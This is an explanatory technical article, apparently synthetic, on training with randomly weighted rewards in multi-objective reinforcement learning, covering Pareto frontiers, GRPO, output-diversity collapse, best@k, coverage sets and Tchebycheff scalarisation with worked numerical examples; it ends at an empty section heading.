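# Training with randomly weighted rewards to cover the Pareto frontier in reinforcement learning

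## Reward vectors, weightings and the Pareto frontier

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error: the system acts, a scoring procedure scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The score for a single step is a reward, and the total over a complete run, or episode, is the return, though designers often count later rewards for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has already written, and an action is the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes an outcome-reward set-up in which the model receives a single reward when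 the response is complete, so the return equals that reward.

Many tasks produce several ratings at once. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), the operator of a hydroelectric reservoir cares about power, irrigation and the risk of floods. Hayes and colleagues note that designers commonly combine such concerns into one number by guesswork, train the system, look at its behaviour and adjust the formula until the behaviour seems acceptable. In training with randomly weighted rewards, designers instead draw the relative importance of the ratings at random, over and over, during training, hoping that the trained system ends up with good solutions for many trade-offs instead of one.

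### One score per test

In code generation, for example, a problem usually comes with unit tests, each of which runs a candidate program on a known input and returns 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The list of these results is the program's reward vector, with one component per test.

Most training reduces the reward vector to a single number. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compares the two usual ways of doing this. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. Suppose there are four tests, and one program passes the first two while another passes the last two. Their reward vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Both programs get a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.5, even though they pass none of the same tests.

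The pass rate carries more information than the binary reward, but it is not clear that training benefits. In the main experiment of Li and colleagues, the pass rate reached 40.9% on a single attempt against 40.6% for the binary reward, and 55.6% against 57.6% with sixteen attempts. They attribute the lack of a clear gain partly to programs that pass only some of the tests, because the updates from these programs push the model in different directions and tend to cancel. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different ranking with another model and training set, where the binary reward cut single-attempt success from 0.211 to 0.092 and the pass rate raised it to 0.257. With either reward, the algorithm is not given information about which tests a program passed.

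### Weightings and weighted sums

A weighting is a list of non-negative numbers, one per component, that sum to 1. It says how much each component counts. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives the weighted sum:

w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

where r is the reward vector, w the weighting and d the number of components. Any formula that turns a reward vector and a weighting into one number is a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is the linear one. The pass rate is a weighted sum with equal weights. The binary reward is not a weighted sum at all, since a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets nothing for the nine.

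The target weighting is the fixed weighting that determines the system's final score. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the weight on power output need not double the power. The weights affect which behaviour scores highest, and as they change, that behaviour may change in jumps or hardly at all.

### Four answers to one prompt

In this example, a prompt has two reward components and four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The table gives each answer's reward vector, its weighted sums under two weightings, and a quantity from the training algorithm, explained below.

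| Answer | Reward vector | Score, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Score, weights (0.9, 0.1) | Group advantage, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.76 |
| C | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| D | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | +1.68 |

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. None of these four dominates another. A has the highest first score and B the highest second score, so none of the others can dominate either of them. C beats D on the first component but loses to it on the second, so neither dominates the other. C also beats A on the second component and B on the first, so neither A nor B dominates C. D would dominate a fifth answer at (0.6, 0.6), because D is better on both components.

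An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other answer dominates it, and the reward vectors of all the Pareto-optimal answers make up the Pareto frontier. Here, all four answers are Pareto-optimal. The frontier depends on which answers the model can produce, though. If it could also write an answer worth (1, 1), that answer would dominate the other four and the frontier would contain only (1, 1). In principle, coding tasks normally have such an answer, since a correct program passes every test. Trade-offs arise among the programs that the model can produce so far.

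Hayes and colleagues define dominance between policies, using each policy's expected return on every component, and the result can differ from comparing single answers. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has the expected vector (0.5, 0.5). The policy that always writes D dominates it, even though D dominates neither A nor B. Someone who wants a collection of different answers to choose from would therefore compare single answers, while someone who wants good average behaviour would compare policies.

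With equal weights, D has the highest score by a wide margin. A scores highest with weights (0.9, 0.1), and B scores highest with (0.1, 0.9). C does not score highest under any weighted sum, so it is the only one of the four that is not a supported solution. A learner that maximises the equal-weight score needs to keep only D.

### How training arrives at D

Policy-gradient methods are the standard way to maximise reward with language models. The model samples a response, the scorer rates it, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of that response in proportion to its reward. Raw rewards make the updates noisy, so the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would normally get on this prompt, to get the advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less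 likely.

Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each response gets the advantage

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

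and the algorithm applies this one number to every token of the response. A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from moving too fast, and the original version also penalises drift away from a reference model.

Suppose the group consists of A, B, C and D, with equal weights. The mean reward is 0.5625, and the last column of the table lists the advantages. Training reinforces only D. As D becomes more common, the mean rises towards 0.7, so the other three fall further below it. Once every response in the group is D, all the advantages are zero and learning on this prompt stops.

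GRPO gives A and B identical advantages here because it adds the rewards before normalising them. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each component separately within the group and then adding, so that different reward combinations stay distinct. On the four answers, this separates A from B (about −0.32 and −0.35, before a final rescaling), but D is still the only answer above zero, so training still reinforces only D.

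### The narrowing of outputs

It is no surprise that training discards worse answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it discards equally good ones too. They analyse a simplified policy that picks directly from a finite list of outcomes. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

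pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

so each outcome's push is proportional to how often the policy already picks it. Take two outcomes with the same above-average reward, one at probability 0.3 and the other at 0.2. The first gets a push of 0.3a and the second 0.2a, and the gap widens. (By the same equation the drift stops if every outcome still in play earns the same reward, since all advantages are then zero. The argument needs some worse outcomes to be around.) In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for randomness.

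Language models show a similar pattern, which researchers usually measure with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the pass rate. On held-out contest problems, pass@1 rose from 0.211 to 0.257, while pass@128 fell from 0.541 to 0.516. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that trained models score higher at small k in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, but their base models overtake them as k grows. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128.

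Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@50. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1 per attempt, and the trained model solves the first with probability 0.6 and never solves the second. Average pass@1 then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while average pass@50 falls from over 0.99 to 0.5.

Pass@k is still an indirect measure of variety. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that on any one problem it depends only on the chance that a single attempt is correct, so it cannot distinguish a model with ten correct methods from a model with one. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic. GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers per problem and two measures of randomness in all three repetitions, whereas fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct solutions increased them.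 The two methods did not differ reliably in pass@8 or pass@32. Other work they cite found that GRPO raised the randomness of individual tokens in larger models, so the direction of the effect is unsettled.

Other stages of training also reduce output diversity, perhaps more than reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. In the version that learns to reason step by step, supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses) removed 62% of the original variety in meaning, and later reinforcement learning restored 4 percentage points. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. If a model produces a narrow range of outputs after GRPO, the range may therefore have been narrow before GRPO began.

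Unlike those measurements, reward-space diversity is based on reward vectors. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the average distance between the reward vectors of the candidates in a pool. One of the paper's tasks is a maze in which the route that collects the most gold is not the route that collects the most diamonds or avoids the most lava. On held-out mazes, training with GRPO and equal weights reduced reward-space diversity from 0.905 to 0.003, which means the trained model's candidates had practically identical reward vectors.

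### Best@k and search

Always answering D is right if the model gives one answer and the target weighting is known. But many systems now generate a pool of candidates and pick from it, either in a single round or in an evolutionary loop that gives good candidates back to the model to improve. For these systems, the relevant measure is best@k, the expected score of the best of k candidates under the target weighting. Bagirov and colleagues call it max@k, and it extends pass@k to scores between 0 and 1.

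Given n sampled answers, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) supplies an unbiased estimate. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, g₁ to gₙ. The i-th score is the highest in C(i−1, k−1) of the C(n, k) possible subsets of size k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so

best@k ≈ Σ C(i−1, k−1) gᵢ / C(n, k), summing from i = k to n.

For one sample each of A, B, C and D under equal weights, this gives 0.5625 at k = 1, about 0.617 at k = 2 and 0.7 at k = 4. A policy that always writes D gets 0.7 at every k, so training that produces this policy improves the single answer but removes any benefit from extra candidates.

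In this toy case the loss does no harm, because D is the best answer available. In the maze experiments it did. The GRPO model's best@k was 0.432 with either three or thirty candidates, because it had converged on a mediocre compromise and extra candidates offered nothing better. The untrained model scored 0.341 with three candidates and 0.714 with thirty, so with a large enough pool it beat the model that GRPO had optimised for that score.

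Variety alone does not raise best@k. Under equal weights, for example, adding A and B to a pool that already contains D changes nothing. Variety helps when the model cannot yet predict which approach will score best on a given prompt, or when the final judge uses different weights (at (0.9, 0.1), A scores 0.9 and D still scores 0.7). Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues add a third, more speculative reason: a candidate that scores poorly now may contain part of a strategy that later leads to a better one.

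### Drawing the weighting at random

If a fixed weighting makes the model commit to D, an obvious remedy is to vary the weighting during training. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which draws a new weighting for each episode and uses it to combine the separate scores into the single number that drives the update. The weighting is often drawn from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible weighting equally likely. The designer may or may not give the policy the weighting as an input.

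Random weighting might produce either many specialised solutions or one average solution. Among the four answers, a draw of (0.9, 0.1) favours A, a draw of (0.1, 0.9) favours B, and a draw near the middle favours D. A model might learn to produce all three. Equally, updates towards A and updates towards B might largely cancel out. D is worth 0.7 under every weighting, while A and B each average 0.5 across all weightings, so a policy that must choose one answer without knowing the weighting should again choose D.

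In one direct test, a model trained with random weightings it could not see performed much like one trained on the average reward. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require combining several paragraphs, and scored each cited paragraph and the final answer separately. Ordinary GRPO reached a best@30 of 0.728 with a reward-space diversity of 0.054. GRPO with the hidden random weightings also reached 0.728, with a diversity of 0.061.

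## Deciding whether several solutions are needed

Training for many trade-offs takes more effort than training for one, and the extra solutions are wasted if nobody will choose among them. The two standard surveys of multi-objective reinforcement learning help a designer decide whether several solutions are needed before picking an algorithm. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, begin with an objection to the whole field, based on Sutton's reward hypothesis that a single reward signal can express any goal. If the hypothesis is right, a designer could always choose a scalarisation and build an ordinary single-reward task whose expected return equals the scalarised value. Roijers and colleagues reply that multi-objective methods are useful where one of these two steps fails, and describe three such scenarios.

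In the unknown-weights scenario, the weights become known only after training. Suppose a city wants its transport system to cut delays and pollution. Economists can convert both into money, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and replanning every day may take too long. The planner can instead prepare a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for every possible price, then look up the right one each morning.

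In the decision-support scenario, nobody can state the weights even when it is time to choose a policy. A new train line might spoil a view that no one knows how to price, or the members of a committee might disagree about the weights. The system then offers a set of policies, and people choose one. Roijers and colleagues, drawing on decision analysis, note that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives.

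In the known-weights scenario, one policy is enough. If the scalarisation is a weighted sum, the designer can apply it to every reward vector and use a standard algorithm. This case is difficult only if the scalarisation is non-linear.

Hayes and colleagues add three scenarios. In interactive decision support, the system prompts the user for preferences while it is still learning the task, and ends with one policy. With a dynamic utility function, preferences change over time, as when a new government inherits a military purchasing plan, so having a set of policies ready avoids a period of poor behaviour during retraining. In review and adjust, users pick a policy, then review it and may change their minds. They may even change the reward vector. For example, a traffic planner who finds high pollution around a school could add a separate component for pollution near schools.

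### Which set each case calls for

Both surveys derive the solution to a multi-objective problem from the user's utility function, the scalarisation that expresses what the user wants. They reject assuming by default that the solution is the whole Pareto frontier. A coverage set has to contain a best policy for every utility function the user might have, so its size depends on which utility functions the designer can rule out.

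If the utility is some weighted sum, a convex coverage set suffices because it contains a best policy for every weighting. If the designer knows only that the utility is increasing (more of one component, with no less of the others, never lowers it), the safe choice is a Pareto coverage set, which contains one policy for each reward vector on the frontier. The other factor is whether users will accept a stochastic policy, one that makes random choices. Roijers and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where choosing at random may be inappropriate. Their taxonomy is as follows, where a stationary policy is one that depends only on the current state.

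| Policies needed | Utility | Deterministic policies only | Stochastic policies allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Weighted sum | One stationary policy | The same |
| One | Any increasing function | One policy, possibly non-stationary | A random mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
| Several | Weighted sum | Convex coverage set | The same |
| Several | Any increasing function | Pareto coverage set, including non-stationary policies | Convex coverage set, from which the user can build mixtures |

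If each of the four answers from the previous section is treated as a policy that always writes that answer, the convex coverage set is A, B and D, because C is never the best under a weighted sum. The Pareto coverage set also contains C. But a policy that writes A one third of the time and D two thirds of the time averages (0.8, 0.47), which dominates C at (0.8, 0.3), so C is redundant if the user accepts mixtures. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a Pareto coverage set is needed only when several policies are required, the utility may be non-linear, and randomness is not allowed.

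The table includes non-stationary policies because they can replace a mixture. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two yields about 1.5 per step on each component, and this policy dominates always taking (1, 1) when the discount factor (the weight on a reward one step later) is above 0.5.

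### Average outcomes and single outcomes

The table assumes that users care about average returns. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria, where r is the random reward vector of one run and u the utility function:

utility of the expected return = u(E[r])

expected utility of the return = E[u(r)]

Suppose that D is unavailable and the utility is the lower of the two scores. A policy that writes A or B with equal probability has an expected vector of (0.5, 0.5), so the utility of its expected return is 0.5. Its expected utility is 0, because each answer scores 0 on one component. A policy that always writes C gets 0.3 by either criterion, so it is worse than the random policy on the utility of expected return but better on expected utility.

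The right criterion depends on how people use the policy. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so early days make up for late ones and the average matters. The other pays a fine for each late arrival, so every journey has to be on time. With a weighted sum, the two criteria are equivalent, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

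It does matter for coverage sets, though. A user who will receive a single answer might need at least 0.75 on the first component and 0.25 on the second. The mixture of A and D meets both thresholds on average, but neither A nor D meets both, so this user needs C after all. Nobody had defined a coverage set for expected utility when Hayes and colleagues wrote their survey. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) then proposed one in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* that compares whole distributions of returns instead of their averages. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) developed a related criterion that guarantees higher expected utility for a large class of users.

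With a non-linear utility, a single policy can also need the reward signal after training has ended. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes an agent that first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses which of the two to add. If the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, an agent that remembers its first reward can always reach 4, while one that sees only the current state averages 2. On a physical robot, observing rewards after training may mean keeping expensive sensors in place.

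In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third option, applying the utility at every step and then summing the results. They argue that one problem can need all three. For example, a worker handling toxic substances can be harmed by one large dose, a month's total or years of low exposure. The per-step and whole-run criteria are the same for a language model that receives a single reward at the end of its response.

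### Where random weightings fit

Methods that draw random weightings usually belong in the third row of the table. They assume that the eventual utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and they aim to find a convex coverage set. The simplest version trains separately for each weighting. Another version saves computation by training a single weight-conditioned policy, which receives the weighting as an input. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses this version and draws a weighting uniformly at each training iteration, so that a user can supply any weighting later.

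If the policy does not see the weighting and writes only one answer, the method reduces to the case in the first row, which is consistent with the MuSiQue result above.

Training a separate policy for each weighting does not guarantee a spread of solutions. Hayes and colleagues tried this on a simulated dam with two reward components, flooding and unmet water demand. They drew 30 weightings uniformly and trained one policy for each, but the vast majority of the solutions were close together. A related algorithm that explicitly rewarded distance between solutions found a wider range in one training run. The clustering could be harmless for users with weighted-sum preferences, since one policy may be nearly the best under most weightings. But the dam's operators had not committed to weighted-sum preferences, so the missing policies could matter to them.

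### Training for variety when the target is fixed

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues depart from this scheme. Their target weighting is a known weighted sum, so the surveys' approach would call for one policy, but they train the model to produce a varied set of answers. The supported answers they want in that set form the smallest convex coverage set. They want the best score under the target weighting, and they expect a search step to pick from a pool of candidates. They state explicitly that they are not preparing for an unknown user.

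This does not contradict the surveys, because their result concerns the expected score of a single run, while search keeps the best of several. Suppose two methods each solve a different half of a class of problems, and a model cannot tell which half a problem belongs to. A single attempt succeeds half the time, whichever method the model uses. A model that always uses the first method still succeeds half the time, however many candidates it writes. With two candidates, a model that picks a method at random for each succeeds 75% of the time, and one that deliberately uses each method once always succeeds. The target is the same for all three models.

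Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest that varying the reward weighting may also help during training. Under a fixed weighting, the updates make any candidate that scores below the group's average less likely, even if it is the only one that does well on some component. If the weighting varies and the reward goes to the best candidate in a set, such a candidate can earn credit whenever the randomly drawn weights favour its strengths. The model may then keep the strategy long enough to improve it until it also wins under the target weighting. They offer this as a possible explanation for their results, including a maze task on which their model beat one trained directly on the target weighting, but they have not isolated the mechanism.

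The idea has a precedent in multi-objectivisation, which means splitting one goal into several, or adding helper goals, to make a search easier. The usual motive, given in *Multi-Objectivizing Software Configuration Tuning (for a single performance concern)* (2021), is that a search following one score can get stuck at a local optimum, and further objectives can help it escape. But *Multi-objectivization Inspired Metaheuristics for the Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) cites an argument that splitting a goal can also make a problem harder, because the search has less guidance when many solutions are incomparable.

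A need for variety does not by itself justify random weightings, because a designer can instead train on best@k with the weights fixed at their target values, as Bagirov and colleagues do. In the comparison by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, with thirty candidates, the varied-set model beat this alternative on three of the four main tasks and matched it on the fourth.

A small set can also leave out the best answer for the target, even if it has the highest possible average score over weightings for its size. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that a set with the highest possible average contains a best answer for the target if it has room for every supported answer. Among the four answers, the best set of three is A, B and D, with an average of 0.79. The best pair is A and B, with an average of 0.75, compared with 0.745 for D with either of them. If the target weights are equal, this pair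 leaves out D, which scores 0.7, and offers two answers that score 0.5.

### When only one answer will be used

The argument for training a model to produce several solutions is much weaker without a search step. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider it reasonable to train directly on a known weighting when only one response is needed, and their results support this. In one pair of MuSiQue runs, a single answer from the GRPO model scored 0.735 on average, against 0.663 for the model trained for variety. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, barely changed either score. GRPO also did better on a single attempt at competitive programming problems.

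On UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, a single answer from the model trained to produce a varied set scored 0.700, no better than the untrained model and below GRPO's 0.741. With about fifty candidates, it roughly matched GRPO (0.776 against 0.779). The five reward components rose and fell almost together, so there was little to trade off.

A pool also needs a judge that can score every candidate under the target weighting. A programmer may be able to run the tests before release, but someone asking a factual question usually has no correct answer to check against. An unreliable judge may select one of the weaker candidates, and a varied pool is likely to contain more of them.

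### A short guide

- If people will use one answer and the target is a weighted sum, train on that sum.
- If the target is a single non-linear formula, decide whether average or individual outcomes matter before training on it. Random weighted sums are a poor substitute for the formula.
- If the weights will arrive later or keep changing, aim for a convex coverage set, either with a weight-conditioned policy or with separate policies.
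- If people will choose by inspection and their preferences may be non-linear, a convex coverage set is enough only when they accept mixtures and care about averages. Otherwise, look for the rest of the Pareto frontier too.
- If the target is fixed but a reliable scorer will pick from a pool, compare three models at the pool size the system will really use: one trained on the target weighting, one trained on best@k and one trained for a varied set. The varied set is most promising when the components often disagree about which answer is best.

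## Which solutions random weightings can reach

In the long run, training on weighted sums favours an answer only if it scores highest under some weighting. In the running example, A, B and D each do, but C does not. Let w be the weight on the first component and 1 − w the weight on the second. Then A scores w, B scores 1 − w, C scores 0.3 + 0.5w, and D always scores 0.7. B scores highest when w is below 0.3, D when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and A when it is above 0.7. C scores higher than A only if w is below 0.6 and higher than D only if w is above 0.8, so it never scores highest. It comes closest at w = 0.7, where it scores 0.65 and both A and D score 0.70.

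### Regions of weightings

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define an answer's cell as the set of weightings under which it is the single best answer. An answer is supported if its cell is not empty. With two components, the cells are intervals. With three, the possible weightings form a triangle, which the cells divide into polygons. Under the uniform Dirichlet distribution, A and B are each best for 30% of the draws, and D is best for 40%.

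Every non-empty cell has positive probability under the uniform Dirichlet distribution. A finite number of strict inequalities define the cell, one for each rival answer. If a weighting satisfies all of them, so do all weightings close enough to it, and the distribution gives that neighbourhood positive probability. If a cell has probability p, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. In the example, ten draws miss at least one of the three cells about 6% of the time.

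It can take far longer when there are many components. Suppose a coding problem has 32 tests, and one program passes only the first test while another passes the other 31. The first program wins only if its one test has more than half of the total weight. With d components, this happens with probability 0.5^(d−1), which is 1 in 16 for five components and about 1 in two billion for 32. The program is supported, but a realistic training run would never draw a weighting that favours it. (In this case that may be no great loss.)

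Even after training draws a weighting from a cell, the model must produce the cell's answer at least occasionally to learn it, and later updates must not undo that learning.

### The unsupported part of the frontier

C is Pareto-optimal but unsupported. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give a more extreme example, with three answers worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49). Someone who wants a balance would choose the third. But it scores 0.49 under every weighting, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5. If the third answer were worth (0.51, 0.51), it would score highest for 2% of weightings.

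Random weighted sums therefore approximate the supported part of the frontier, which is the smallest convex coverage set. In the first version of their paper, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe training as "a coverage problem over the Pareto front", but they also ask for answers that are each optimal under some weighting, which is a narrower aim. In a later version, they add proofs and correctly say that the objective rewards coverage of supported solutions "but not necessarily the full Pareto front".

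The two claims are equivalent if every component is pass/fail. If a Pareto-optimal program passes at least one test, dividing the weight equally among the tests it passes gives it a score of 1. Any other program that scores 1 must also pass all of those tests, and it must have the same reward vector, because otherwise it would dominate the first program. Every Pareto-optimal pass/fail reward vector is therefore supported. This covers competitive programming and EUREQA, two of the tasks that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use. In EUREQA, the model names five hidden entities and gets one pass/fail score for each. Unsupported answers can arise only with graded scores, such as the fraction of the gold that a route through the maze collects.

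Even with graded scores, someone who cares only about averages doesn't need C, because a mixture of A and D dominates it, as the previous section showed. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that for every unsupported answer, some mixture of supported answers does at least as well on every component. They set up a game in which one player picks a mixture of supported answers and the other picks a weighting that favors the unsupported answer as much as possible. For any weighting, some supported answer scores at least as high as the unsupported one. The minimax theorem then guarantees a single mixture that scores at least as high under every weighting, including those that put all the weight on one component.

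### Stochastic policies and the corners of the frontier

If policies can choose at random, the attainable returns have a simple shape. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that in a finite decision process, the expected return vectors of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, straight edges and corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*

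The reason lies in how often a policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies cannot be negative, and the process must leave each state as often as it enters it (after allowing for starting states and discounting). These conditions are linear, so the possible frequencies form a polytope. The expected return on each component is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the possible return vectors form a polytope too. In the example, the return vectors form a triangle with corners A, B and D. C lies inside the triangle, and the frontier consists of the edges from B to D and from D to A.

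Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, so weighted sums can now in principle reach the whole frontier. This fails if only deterministic policies are allowed. In practice, training on weighted sums still tends to return the corners. At w = 0.7, every mixture of A and D scores 0.7, as do A and D themselves. At w = 0.69 only D is best, and at w = 0.71 only A is. A random draw has zero probability of being exactly 0.7, and even if it were, the tie would not determine which mixture training returned.

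With two components, a designer can find the corners of the frontier and join neighbouring ones with straight lines. With three or more, the frontier can include flat faces, and the designer must also work out which corners share a face. Li, Ju and Shroff's algorithm recovers the exact frontier by using the fact that neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. It solves one weighted-sum problem to find a first corner. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that corner's policy in one state, works out which faces meet at the corner, and repeats these two steps at each new corner. With five states and five actions, it checks 20 candidates per corner, out of 3,125 deterministic policies. The algorithm needs a full description of a small process, so it is more useful for checking other methods than for training a language model.

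A penalty for drifting away from a reference model, like the one in the original version of GRPO, smooths out the corners. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain that with such a penalty each weighting has a single best policy, which changes continuously with the weighting. For one prompt, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(score / β)

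where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model picks the four answers with equal probability and β is 0.1. At w = 0.7, the best policy writes A and D 38% of the time each, C 23% and B about 1%. Its average reward vector is (0.833, 0.343), slightly worse on both components than an equal mixture of A and D, which averages (0.85, 0.35). A weaker penalty reduces this loss but makes the change more abrupt. At β = 0.01, the policy writes D over 99% of the time at w = 0.65 and A over 99% of the time at w = 0.75.

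Mixtures still do not help someone who receives a single response and wants a compromise. The designer needs a different scalarisation to make C the best answer.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation uses an ideal point z, which is at least as high on each component as the best score achievable on that component. An answer's loss is its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point:

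loss = maxᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ)

The answer with the smallest loss is selected. The table applies this rule to the example, with (1, 1) as the ideal point. The second and third columns use the weights (0.78, 0.22), and the last two show the values of w for which each answer is selected.

| Answer | Weighted shortfalls | Loss | Wins under weighted sums | Wins under Tchebycheff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
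| A | 0 and 0.220 | 0.220 | w above 0.70 | w above 0.83 |
| B | 0.780 and 0 | 0.780 | w below 0.30 | w below 0.23 |
| C | 0.156 and 0.154 | 0.156 | never | w from 0.70 to 0.83 |
| D | 0.234 and 0.066 | 0.234 | w from 0.30 to 0.70 | w from 0.23 to 0.70 |

C has the lowest Tchebycheff loss at these weights because its two weighted shortfalls are small and almost equal. Unlike in a weighted sum, the weights here specify the ratio between the shortfalls, so the component with the larger weight has to come closer to its ideal value. At w = 0.8, for instance, the weighted sum selects A and the Tchebycheff loss selects C.

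*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a classical theorem that a solution minimises this loss for some weighting if and only if it is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other solution is better on every component. Weak optimality allows some dominated solutions. An example from Qiu and colleagues includes options worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). The second dominates the first, but both have a loss of 0.18 with the ideal point (1, 1) and weights (0.9, 0.1). If a weighting has only one best solution, that solution is Pareto-optimal.

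The same formula can select mixtures. Another example from Qiu and colleagues has two options, worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). A weighted sum selects one option or the other unless the weights are equal, in which case every mixture ties. Minimizing the Tchebycheff loss of the average reward vector, with the ideal point (0.8, 0.8), instead gives a policy that picks the second option with probability w. For example, w = 0.75 gives an average of (0.65, 0.35). As w rises from 0 to 1, the solution moves smoothly from one end of the frontier to the other.

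This happens only if the loss is applied to the average rewards across responses. If a designer puts the Tchebycheff formula into GRPO's reward, each response is scored separately. The expected loss of a mixture is then the average of the two options' losses, so a mixture can at most tie with the better option. In the four-answer example, scoring responses separately can lead to C, while scoring the average can lead to a mixture of A and D. The first method optimizes expected utility and the second optimizes the utility of the expected return, as defined in the previous section.

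### Smoothing the maximum

The maximum in the Tchebycheff formula slows training down. Only the component with the largest weighted shortfall affects the loss, and once it improves, another component may take its place, so the updates can swing back and forth. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

smooth loss = τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ) / τ)

where τ controls the amount of smoothing. The result exceeds the Tchebycheff loss by at most τ log d, where d is the number of components, and it approaches that loss as τ goes to zero. All components now affect the loss, though the largest shortfalls matter most. If all the weights are positive, a dominated solution can no longer tie with the one that dominates it.

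For convex problems, smoothing the Tchebycheff loss reduces the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best loss from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on a dataset of indoor scenes with three prediction tasks, a single network trained with the Tchebycheff loss was on average 5.67% worse than three separate networks, while one trained with the smooth loss was 8.54% better.

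If τ is too large, the smoothed formula acts like a weighted sum and again misses some Pareto-optimal solutions. At weights (0.78, 0.22) and a τ of 0.1, C still has the lowest loss, at 0.224 against 0.231 for A. When τ is 0.5, no weighting selects C. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough τ makes every Pareto-optimal solution reachable. If the frontier is convex, as it is for stochastic policies in a finite process, any positive τ is small enough.

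The benefit of replacing weighted sums depends on the shape of the frontier. Lin and colleagues trained models to output a solution for any weighting on eleven test problems. They then measured the gap in hypervolume, the volume of the region that a set of solutions dominates, between each model's solutions and the true frontier. The smooth loss had the smallest gap on ten problems. For a rocket injector design, its gap was 0.011, compared with 0.142 for weighted sums. On the eleventh problem, a hatch cover, weighted sums did slightly better (0.0079 against 0.0080).

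### A continuous path along the frontier

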